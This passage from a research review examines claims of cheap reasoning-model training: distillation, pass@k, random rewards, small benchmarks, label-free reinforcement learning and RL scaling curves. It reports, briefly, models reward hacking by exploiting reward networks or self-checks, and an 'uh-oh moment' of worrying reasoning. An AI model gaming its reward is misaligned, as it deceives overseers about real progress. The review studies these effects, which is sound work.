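The three distilled models also depend on Alibaba's pre-training. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pre-training text already contained large amounts of reasoning, and that their 1,000 examples only activated an ability the model already had. According to their grader, only 53.6% of the example solutions reached the right answer. Examples with so many wrong answers could more plausibly teach a model to write long, self-checking solutions than teach it new mathematics.

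Ye and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for Qwen2.5, and 60.4% on MATH-500, compared with 94.8%. The two models have the same size and architecture, and Ye and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to better pre-training data, particularly in mathematics and code. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes from s1 that the ability to reason is latent in the pre-trained weights.

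This experiment is a strong reason not to credit the 817 examples with the whole result, but it doesn't establish what the newer model learned in pre-training. The same gap would appear if that model had picked up general mathematical skill, or if it had seen worked solutions from other reasoning models or the test questions.

### Measuring ability with many attempts

Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because it rewards a model for answers that the model has already managed to produce. It might teach new methods, or it might make existing ones more reliable. The usual way to tell these apart is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

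pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first on 20% of attempts and the second on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

On a normal test, which allows one attempt, the trained model scores four times as high as the base model. With 128 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still fails the second. In this example, training made the model much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

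Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On six mathematics tests, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that another group had trained by GRPO on two sets of school and competition problems. They gave both versions the same prompts, without worked examples. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every test as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

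Reinforcement learning put Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models with strong AIME scores, nearly 30 points ahead of their base models when each had few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them too as the number of attempts grew. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, all with a large gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. Distilled models, by contrast, solved problems that their base models did not, which suggests that they had learned new methods from the teacher.

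AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing blindly 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems. The trained model had one for four of six. They also compared base and trained models in the same way on coding tasks, where passing all the unit tests by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the result, although six problems are very few.

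A high pass@k also doesn't make an ability usable, because a person with 128 different answers to a hard problem still needs a way to recognize the right one. A training run that raises a model's success rate from one attempt in fifty to most attempts is valuable, even if the base model could in principle have found the right answer.

Researchers dispute the broader conclusion that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base. A team at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves if training continues long enough on varied tasks. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that it combines existing skills into new ones, while Sun and colleagues (2025) found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) described this disagreement in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining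 to Post-Training* and found evidence for both sides in chess puzzles. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a base model's abilities.

Yue and colleagues limited their claim to current methods and expected longer training and richer tasks to do better. The dispute matters less for claims of very cheap training, because the positive results rely on long runs or special training schedules, and a $30 run is necessarily short. Unless its developers show otherwise, it is reasonable to assume that such a run mostly brought out what the base model could already do.

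### Gains from random rewards

Claims of cheap reinforcement learning are hardest to reconcile with experiments that use random rewards. In these experiments, the checking program returns 1 or 0 at random, so the reward carries no information about which attempts were right.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, gives the best-known numbers. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500. Correct rewards improved it by 29.1 points, so nearly three quarters of the apparent benefit did not require rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

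*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same set-up. Random rewards again helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B noticeably, as did rewards for matching a wrong answer. Neither type of reward helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy eventually fell. The instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model gained very little, perhaps because its earlier fine-tuning had already brought out the same skills.

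Researchers have offered three explanations, which *Checking the Checkers* treats as unresolved:

- The limit on how far one update can change the model might favour its existing habits. The limit applies to relative changes in a token's probability, so it restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Random updates could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which happens to work well on these problems.
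- Qwen might have seen the test in pre-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new test that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains.
- Stronger models might simply benefit more from any training of this kind. Some experiments have found gains outside the Qwen family and calculated that the first effect is too small to matter.

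*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination. It proposes that, under random rewards, the update limit makes the model's choices less varied, so it chooses its preferred answers more often. The paper also notes that its training problems appear in none of the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a published list may be incomplete and the evidence of memorization concerns the test problems, not the training problems.

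*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also removed the maths problems. In one experiment, an OLMo 2 model received random tokens preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on the last line. In another, it received only the random tokens. The rewards were random in both experiments, but the results differed sharply, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. The paper concludes that the instruction can bring out useful behaviour the model is already capable of, which random updates then reinforce. The effect therefore seems less likely to be peculiar to Qwen, though its size clearly depends on the model.

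Any of these explanations should lower our confidence in a cheap reinforcement learning result that relies on Qwen and an old mathematics test. A gain of 15 or 20 points there might not require a valid reward. Running the same recipe with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on valid ones, and that control is affordable for a project costing $30 or even $4,500.

### Thirty questions and unstable baselines

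AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Sky-T1 beat o1-preview by one question. NovaSky also reported that adding coding examples to its first, mathematics-only training set lowered the AIME score from 43.3% to 36.7%, a drop of two questions, and it suggested that mathematics and coding need different styles of reasoning.

Ordinary sampling error is much larger than that. If a model can solve half of all AIME-like problems, its score on a random set of 30 will fall between about 32% and 68% in 95% of cases. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but a lot remains. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for how training on all 59,000 examples compared with training on their chosen 1,000, and it ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The test therefore can't show that the extra 58,000 examples were useless.

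A model that picks its words at random will get different questions right each time. Ye and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging 16 attempts per question, and *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the technical summary for the DeepScaleR model, reports scores averaged the same way. Averaging can't correct for the small number of questions or show how the score would vary between training runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix the order of the data and other random choices. The DeepScaleR summary lists 43% at the end of the second training stage and 38% at the start of the third. These scores may come from different saved versions of the model, but the five-point gap is a third of the total gain that the project reported.

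The baselines vary as well. Three of the projects started from the same Qwen model and compared themselves with o1-preview, but their reports disagree about how good both models were:

| | NovaSky | Ye and colleagues | Muennighoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 16.5% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 76.2% | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| o1-preview, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 44.6% | 44.6% |
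| o1-preview, MATH-500 | 81.4% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

Luo and colleagues also used 40.0% as o1-preview's AIME score. Sky-T1 at 43.3% and DeepScaleR at 43.1% both beat o1-preview on that figure, but lose to it if its score is taken as 44.6%. LIMO's AIME gain over its starting model is 40.6 points using LIMO's own baseline score for that model, and 30.4 points using the one in *s1*.

Headline comparisons can make a gain look even larger. *s1* reports in its abstract that the model beats o1-preview by up to 27% in relative terms. The difference on AIME 2024 is 12.1 percentage points, or 5.4 without the "Wait" trick. The researchers also chose that trick over its alternatives because it gave the best AIME 2024 score, so they used the same 30 questions to choose the method and to report its success.

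Ye and colleagues reported that LIMO gained an average of 40.5 points over ten tests, compared with Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public mathematics set. That fine-tuning had lowered Qwen2.5's average from 49.9% to 32.3%. LIMO gained 22.9 points over the untouched model and 14.5 over the same model trained on 114,000 solutions from R1. The paper's text also gives o1-preview's average as 67.8%, but the ten scores in its results table average 61.1%, which makes LIMO's lead larger.

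Formatting alone can raise a model's score. When NovaSky checked QwQ's solutions to a set of coding problems by looking for the program only in the last block of code, about 25% passed. After GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same solutions in a standard layout, over 90% passed. A student model could therefore show a large improvement after learning only where to put its answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found a related problem in reinforcement learning experiments. Putting questions into Qwen's official chat format substantially lowers the base models' scores, so training that starts from this format partly recovers ability that the format had hidden.

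### Test questions in the training data

Developers usually check their own training examples for overlap with the test. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training questions that shared any run of eight words or word fragments with their benchmarks, and Luo and colleagues also compared their training and test sets. Neither check covers Alibaba's pre-training text, which may have contained test questions. The 2024 AIME took place around the start of February, so its problems and published solutions had been online for months when Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September.

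The evidence of memorization is much stronger for MATH-500 than for AIME 2024. In the reconstruction test, Qwen2.5-Math completed over half of the MATH-500 problems from memory, or something close to it. This makes the MATH-500 scores of Sky-T1, s1 and LIMO, which range from 82% to 95%, hard to interpret, though it doesn't prove that the 32-billion-parameter model they were built on had also memorized the problems.

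LIMO has the best defence against this objection. Ye and colleagues built further tests from recent Chinese examinations, partly to avoid contamination, and none of their training examples were in Chinese. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on the 2024 Chinese high-school mathematics league from 27.3% to 75.4%. An improvement that large is difficult to explain by memorized AIME questions, and it supports the view that fine-tuning brought out a general skill. The gain was smaller on the 2024 college entrance examination, from 72.1% to 81.0%, but the starting model already did well there.

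The first cheap models also changed quickly, which makes later comparisons harder. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses s1.1-32B as its reference model from the s1 family. This version was trained on R1's solutions instead of Gemini's, and its developers describe it as better. Someone who cites a later s1 score alongside the original 7 GPU-hours may be combining the newer model's score with the older model's training time.

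### Questions to put to a cheap training claim

- What model did the training start from? If a different base model gives a much lower score with the same data, as Qwen1.5 did with LIMO's, pre-training deserves much of the credit.
- Did a stronger model write any of the training text, or any of the text that an earlier version learned from? DeepScaleR's reinforcement learning had no teacher, but its starting model did.
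- How many examples did the developers generate, test and discard to get the final set?
- Was the task broad? A result on Countdown or one mathematics competition doesn't put a price on general reasoning.
- How well did the starting model do with the most favourable prompt and answer format, and does the gain survive against the highest baseline that anyone has published for it?
- Is the lead larger than two or three questions, and does it hold across repeated attempts and training runs?
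- Does the gain also appear on questions published after the base model's pre-training ended?
- For reinforcement learning, how much of the gain remains with random rewards, and how does the base model compare when both get a hundred attempts?

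## Counting the human input

Several of these cheap projects also reportedly needed very few human examples, and some methods are described as needing none. "Without human supervision" can mean at least five things, and a method that fits one meaning may still depend on people in other ways.

| What people no longer supply | Result | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | R1-Zero | Questions, correct answers, tests for code |
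| Ratings of which answer is better | R1-Zero | Questions, correct answers, tests for code |
| Correct answers | Majority-vote and confidence rewards | Questions |
| Questions | Absolute Zero | Task types, reward rules, a programming language |
| Any text at all | None of these | Pre-training text |

The last row applies to every model in this section, because they all start from a base model trained on trillions of tokens, most of them written by people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare their method to AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games by playing against itself. But AlphaZero started with only the rules, while a language model has already been trained on a large part of the web.

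### R1-Zero's questions and rewards

DeepSeek deliberately trained R1-Zero without worked solutions. Guo and colleagues suspected that imitating people would stop the model from finding better methods, partly because written solutions often leave out the author's checking and second thoughts. The prompt only required the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to score the reasoning, because models in long training runs learn to exploit such networks, raising their reward without improving their work (reward hacking).

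The supplement by Guo and colleagues lists four kinds of reasoning question:

| Type | Questions | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Compare with the reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | Run hidden tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Match the multiple-choice option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Match the option or number |

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct. Programs generated some of the logic puzzles, but many of the other questions came from examinations, competitions and websites. The number of training steps was already a reason to think the list may be incomplete, and the supplement's text mentions another 8,000 bug-fixing problems that may not be in the table.

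R1-Zero was trained without worked solutions, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the most common of several answers was scored. This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can work without them. However, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's pre-training text already contained a large amount of reasoning. The model could therefore write plausible solutions from the start, and reinforcement learning could select among them.

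### What R1 added and why

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek addressed these problems in R1 with more data, which people helped prepare.

The first addition was a few thousand "cold-start" examples. R1-Zero generated solutions, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people then checked the results. Guo and colleagues say the purpose was mainly commercial, since users prefer reasoning that sounds like someone thinking in the first person. They also warn that this style could make users trust the model too much.

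After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek assembled the roughly 800,000 fine-tuning samples. About 600,000 were correct answers to reasoning problems, generated by the partly trained model. DeepSeek-V3 compared answers with a reference when a simple rule couldn't check them. The other 200,000 samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and included some of V3's fine-tuning data. For some of these, V3 wrote a thought process, and annotators checked its accuracy.

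The preference rewards in the final round of reinforcement learning came from reward models, so people didn't rate every answer. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the order varied, and DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 of these pairs. It trained a second on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

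The scores that Guo and colleagues report after each stage show what the additions achieved:

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first reinforcement learning | After 800,000 samples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
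| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The additions did little for mathematics and science. R1 scores two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, a difference of less than one question, and lower on the other mathematics test and on GPQA. Programming improved much more, with the LiveCodeBench score rising by 16 points and the Codeforces rating from 1,444 to 2,029. R1 also had further reinforcement learning and new code data, so it isn't clear how much of that gain came from human input. The clearest benefit of the extra human input was a more usable product, since R1 is far better at following instructions and writing answers that judges prefer.

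### Training on one question

Other researchers kept the correct answers but used far fewer questions. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) used only one. Training can still work if some attempts at the question succeed and others fail. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues cite the result as a substantial improvement in mathematical reasoning.

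*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics question also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic question that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one, and the method outperformed training on larger datasets. But a developer has to find or design such a question, so the number of questions used in training understates the work. One question can't teach a model much chemistry, so the improvement more plausibly comes from knowledge and habits the model acquired in pre-training.

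### Majority votes instead of answers

TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, keeps the questions but removes the correct answers. It works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 attempts at a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as correct.
3. The program gives 32 of the attempts a reward of 1 if they match that answer and 0 if they don't.
4. The model is updated by GRPO, as in R1-Zero's training, and votes afresh the next time the question comes up.

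Zuo and colleagues trained separately on the questions of each test and then measured the score on that test:

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

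On MATH-500, the method performed nearly as well as training on the test's real answers. Since the model practises on the test questions, its scores aren't comparable with those of models that see them for the first time. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on tests it hadn't trained on, so it didn't just settle on answers to particular questions.

This experiment saved very little human work. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and the model went through them 80 times, making 64 attempts at each question every time. Those 153,600 attempts replaced 30 whole-number answers that were already public. The method would be more valuable for questions whose answers nobody knows, but it would then be harder to tell whether the votes were right.

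Some of the gain probably came from learning to present an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. A model limited only by its mathematical ability should do best on the easiest questions. Training raised its score on the easiest questions to 71.2% and shortened its answers to them from about 2,300 tokens to 600. Its score on the hardest questions rose by only 17 points. Before training, the model had apparently been rambling, or failing to state its answer in a form the grading program could read.

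Zuo and colleagues offer a different explanation for why training on unreliable votes works. Early in training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of individual rewards were correct. If the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the majority answer and correctly receive 0, even when the majority answer is also wrong.

That 92% overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose that 11 of 64 attempts agree on a wrong answer, 5 are right and 48 are scattered across other wrong answers. The vote gives the correct reward to the 48 scattered attempts, or 75% of the total, but every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. Under GRPO, the 11 popular wrong attempts get an advantage of about +2.2, while the 5 right ones get the same −0.5 as the scattered errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the popular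 wrong answer then gets a larger share of each later vote. It proposes checking the candidate answers with a tool, which restores a source of truth outside the model.

More votes can't solve the problem on their own. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. More attempts reduce the chance variation that comes from using only a few, but a systematic preference for a wrong answer generally can't be detected without outside supervision. Their method addresses only the chance variation. It matched or beat the strongest existing version of this training in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

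### Confidence as the reward

A developer can also reward the model for confidence instead of using voting. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The reward is higher when most of the probability falls on a few tokens. The assumption is that the model tends to be more confident when its answer is right.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared four confidence rewards with majority voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Each formula can reward something other than a good answer. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, which favours short answers. At 99% confidence per token, a 100-token answer scores 0.37 and a 1,000-token answer scores 0.00004. The model learned to write very little. Two others average the model's uncertainty over all the tokens, and the model lowered that average by repeating itself.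 The fourth, self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread, and it held up about as well as voting.

The researchers also trained the model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. It switched between a right and a wrong answer on only three of them. On the other 22, training raised its confidence in its initial answer, whether right or wrong.

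Yet training on one problem could help with another. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the model's most confident attempt was usually wrong. Training on any one of these led the model to solve two unseen problems it had previously got wrong. Those two were favourable cases, because the earlier experiment had already shown that confidence training could correct them. Even so, the result suggests, as the random-reward experiments did, that a higher test score doesn't show that the rewards were accurate.

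### Whether the gains last

The early label-free results came from short runs or small sets of questions. He et al., who include several of TTRL's developers, tested longer training on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting matched or exceeded training with the real answers. Then the model's accuracy fell while its answers to each question kept becoming more consistent. The researchers tuned five reward methods separately, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting they tried. With the most stable settings, training collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. By then the run had used about 68,000 questions, counting repeats, compared with about 333,000 in R1-Zero's run with real answers.

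Their explanation is that voting and confidence rewards mainly strengthen the model's existing preferences. If p is the probability of the majority answer, a full update with the reward held fixed changes the odds as follows:

new p / (1 − new p) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. If each round doubled the odds, an answer that began at 20% would rise to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction.

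The mathematical result assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes. But in one of TTRL's experiments, the model's average score ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote score, so practice on some questions must have changed the majority answer on others. This transfer can lift a model above its initial majority-vote score for a while, but the long runs by He and colleagues suggest that it doesn't continue indefinitely.

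In runs limited to 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. A small set seems to change the model less. In one test, training on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong still improved scores on separate mathematics tests. Label-free training therefore looks safest for briefly adapting a model to a small set of questions, which is how TTRL used it.

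The starting model also matters. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been fine-tuned on R1's outputs remained stable throughout its run. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing under majority voting also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses known correct answers. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and the main long run used one with 1.7 billion parameters. Larger models might last longer, but the training would still depend on their majority answers being correct.

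### Questions written by the model

Absolute Zero removes human-written questions but keeps an outside check. One model plays two roles. As the proposer, it sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new one, often a short program with an input. Python runs the program, rejects it if it fails, and records the output. As the solver, the same model has to work out one missing part:

- the output, given the program and input;
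- an input, given the program and output;
- the program, given examples of its inputs and outputs.

Python checks the solution, so the model isn't rewarded merely for agreeing with itself. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds, which is meant to keep tasks at a useful level of difficulty. This formula gives the highest reward for tasks that are almost too hard, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.875 for one success and 0.5 for four.

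Training on these coding tasks also raised the average mathematics score, by 10.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 15.2 points for the version specialized in code. Code models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning on human-made coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Across coding and mathematics, Absolute Zero beat the previous best models of this type, which had trained on human-made questions from the same fields, by 1.8 points. The lead is narrow, but a tie would have been enough to show that such questions were replaceable here.

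The results depended on the base model. The code version started 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead, which suggests that the human-written code in its pre-training helped. Gains also grew with size, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter code model to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The researchers occasionally saw reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B that worried them, which they called an "uh-oh moment", and they recommended research on safer training.

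He and colleagues argue that such outside checks should remain reliable as a model improves, because Python runs programs equally well however capable the model is. Their evidence is preliminary. Small Qwen models checked their own answers to Countdown, the arithmetic game that TinyZero used, and kept improving without the collapse seen with confidence rewards. The models tried to exploit the check at around step 200 but recovered. Countdown answers are unusually easy to check, so the experiment doesn't show how well self-checking would work on a long proof or an essay.

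### Where the human work has gone

Removing worked solutions makes the questions and checks more important. DeepSeek collected 7,655 competitive programming problems from two websites for R1's cold-start data, but the sites don't publish their tests, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek then used contestants' correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and their incorrect ones to find tests that exposed mistakes. Selecting good tests therefore depended on the earlier work of thousands of programmers. The bug-fixing problems also relied on real software projects with issue reports and unit tests.

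Training agents takes more elaborate preparation, because the checker has to evaluate the result of many actions in a simulated environment. Models can do part of this work too. For example, they largely built the 1,827 environments DeepSeek used for V3.2. People still have to choose the kinds of task and decide what counts as success.

Tasks without a checkable answer depend on scoring guides. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek gave its judging model written instructions to first answer the question itself, then compare the two candidates with its own answer and look for mistakes. The model then had to consider helpfulness, relevance, concision and, where needed, creativity. One such guide can replace thousands of individual ratings, but the results then reflect its author's view of a good answer. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a researcher says human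 preferences are subjective, so they suit this kind of training less well than mathematics and code do.

R1's reported compute cost of $294,000 includes none of this labour, and DeepSeek doesn't say how long its annotators worked or what it paid them. If annotators had spent one minute checking each of the roughly 178,000 general fine-tuning samples, at an assumed $20 an hour, their work would have cost about $59,000. At five minutes each, it would have cost $296,000, and leaving it out would have halved the reported cost. These estimates are only illustrative, and DeepSeek may have had only some of the samples checked.

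Claims that human data is too expensive need the same scrutiny. Zhao and colleagues warn that building large, high-quality datasets may soon become unsustainable, and He and colleagues call the human cost of scaling supervision prohibitive. Both groups use these claims to motivate their methods, but neither supports them with a price for an expert-written problem or a training environment. Without one, we can't tell when it would be cheaper to pay experts than to generate many more attempts.

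### Which human inputs developers can do without

Worked solutions are the human input that could most plausibly be removed. R1-Zero was trained without them in mathematics, programming, logic and multiple-choice science, starting from a large base model already trained on a lot of text containing reasoning. Small models still do better when trained on a stronger model's solutions.

Human preference ratings were unnecessary for the same subjects, but R1 needed preference rewards to become good at general assistance. Another model could supply most of the comparisons, although human annotators still helped to set the style and check the results.

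Majority voting can replace correct answers for short training on mathematics questions, but gains on GPQA were small or absent, and longer training on larger sets collapsed. Training on coding tasks that Python can check has worked without human-written questions, with some benefit to mathematics. Neither result extends to writing, advice or research, where there may be no majority answer and no program that can check the work.

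## Fitting a scaling curve to reinforcement learning

Training on majority votes collapsed after about 1,000 steps, while R1-Zero, which trained on real answers, kept improving for thousands of steps. A developer partway through such a run has to decide whether the rest is worth paying for. In pre-training, developers fit a curve to small runs and extend it to a large one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar method for reinforcement learning and tested it in runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

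### The curve and its parameters

The curve relates the compute C spent on reinforcement learning to the pass rate R, the average share of correct attempts on problems kept out of training:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- R0 is the pass rate before reinforcement learning starts.
- A is the performance ceiling, which the model approaches but never reaches.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
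- B sets the steepness. Going from half of the gain to 90% of it takes 9^(1/B) times the compute, which is nine times if B is 1 and three times if B is 2.

On a logarithmic compute scale, the curve is S-shaped (a sigmoid). Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the ceiling.

Take a hypothetical model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with a Cmid of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2:

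| Compute | (Cmid/C)^B | Share of the total gain | Pass rate | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 4 | 20% | 28% | $2,000 |
| 4,000 GPU-hours | 0.25 | 80% | 52% | $8,000 |
| 16,000 GPU-hours | 0.016 | 98% | 59% | $32,000 |

The first fourfold increase adds 24 points for $6,000, or $250 a point. The second adds about 7 points for $24,000, which is roughly thirteen times as much per point.

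### Predicting the second half of a long run

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, on Nvidia's GB200, a newer and faster chip than the H800. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They held out another 1,000 problems, which the model attempted 16 times each after every 100 training steps. Their fits usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly the time needed to go through the problems once, because the pass rate rises quickly then and does not yet follow the curve.

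The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 predicted a performance ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run stayed close to the curve. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, did much worse. Fitted to the same data, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's predicted ceiling to 0.74 but left the sigmoid's at 0.645.

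This test was less demanding than the size of the run suggests. According to the fitted parameters, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run doubled the compute but improved performance by at most about three percentage points, so even a forecast of no further progress would have come close.

The other tests also extended the curve from a late point in the run. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, the researchers fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. On the fitted curve, the model has made 90% of its gain at the first point and 98% at the second. For the 8-billion-parameter model's standard run, extending the curve from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours covers the stretch from 90% to 97%. These results are good evidence that the curve can predict where a run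 will level off once it has begun to do so, but they don't show that a developer could make the same prediction from the first tenth of a run.

### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

A change to the training recipe can raise the ceiling, A, or only reduce the compute needed to approach it. The clearest example of a higher ceiling came from a change in numerical precision. One program generates the rollouts and another trains on them, and rounding differences make the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so the mismatch distorts it. While training M1, MiniMax had traced the worst of the problem to the model's last layer. When Khatri and colleagues computed that layer in 32-bit arithmetic in both programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fit is right, the old recipe could not have reached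 0.61 with any amount of compute.

The researchers combined their best settings into one recipe, called ScaleRL, and then undid one setting at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Undoing the precision change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the change still helped Scout. The mismatch is most harmful with GRPO-style objectives, and ScaleRL uses a different one. A ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and developers can't count on gaining nine points from the same change.

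Other changes raised the ceiling but slowed the early part of the run:

| ScaleRL run | Fitted ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half of the gain (Cmid) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, about 14,000 tokens per answer, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

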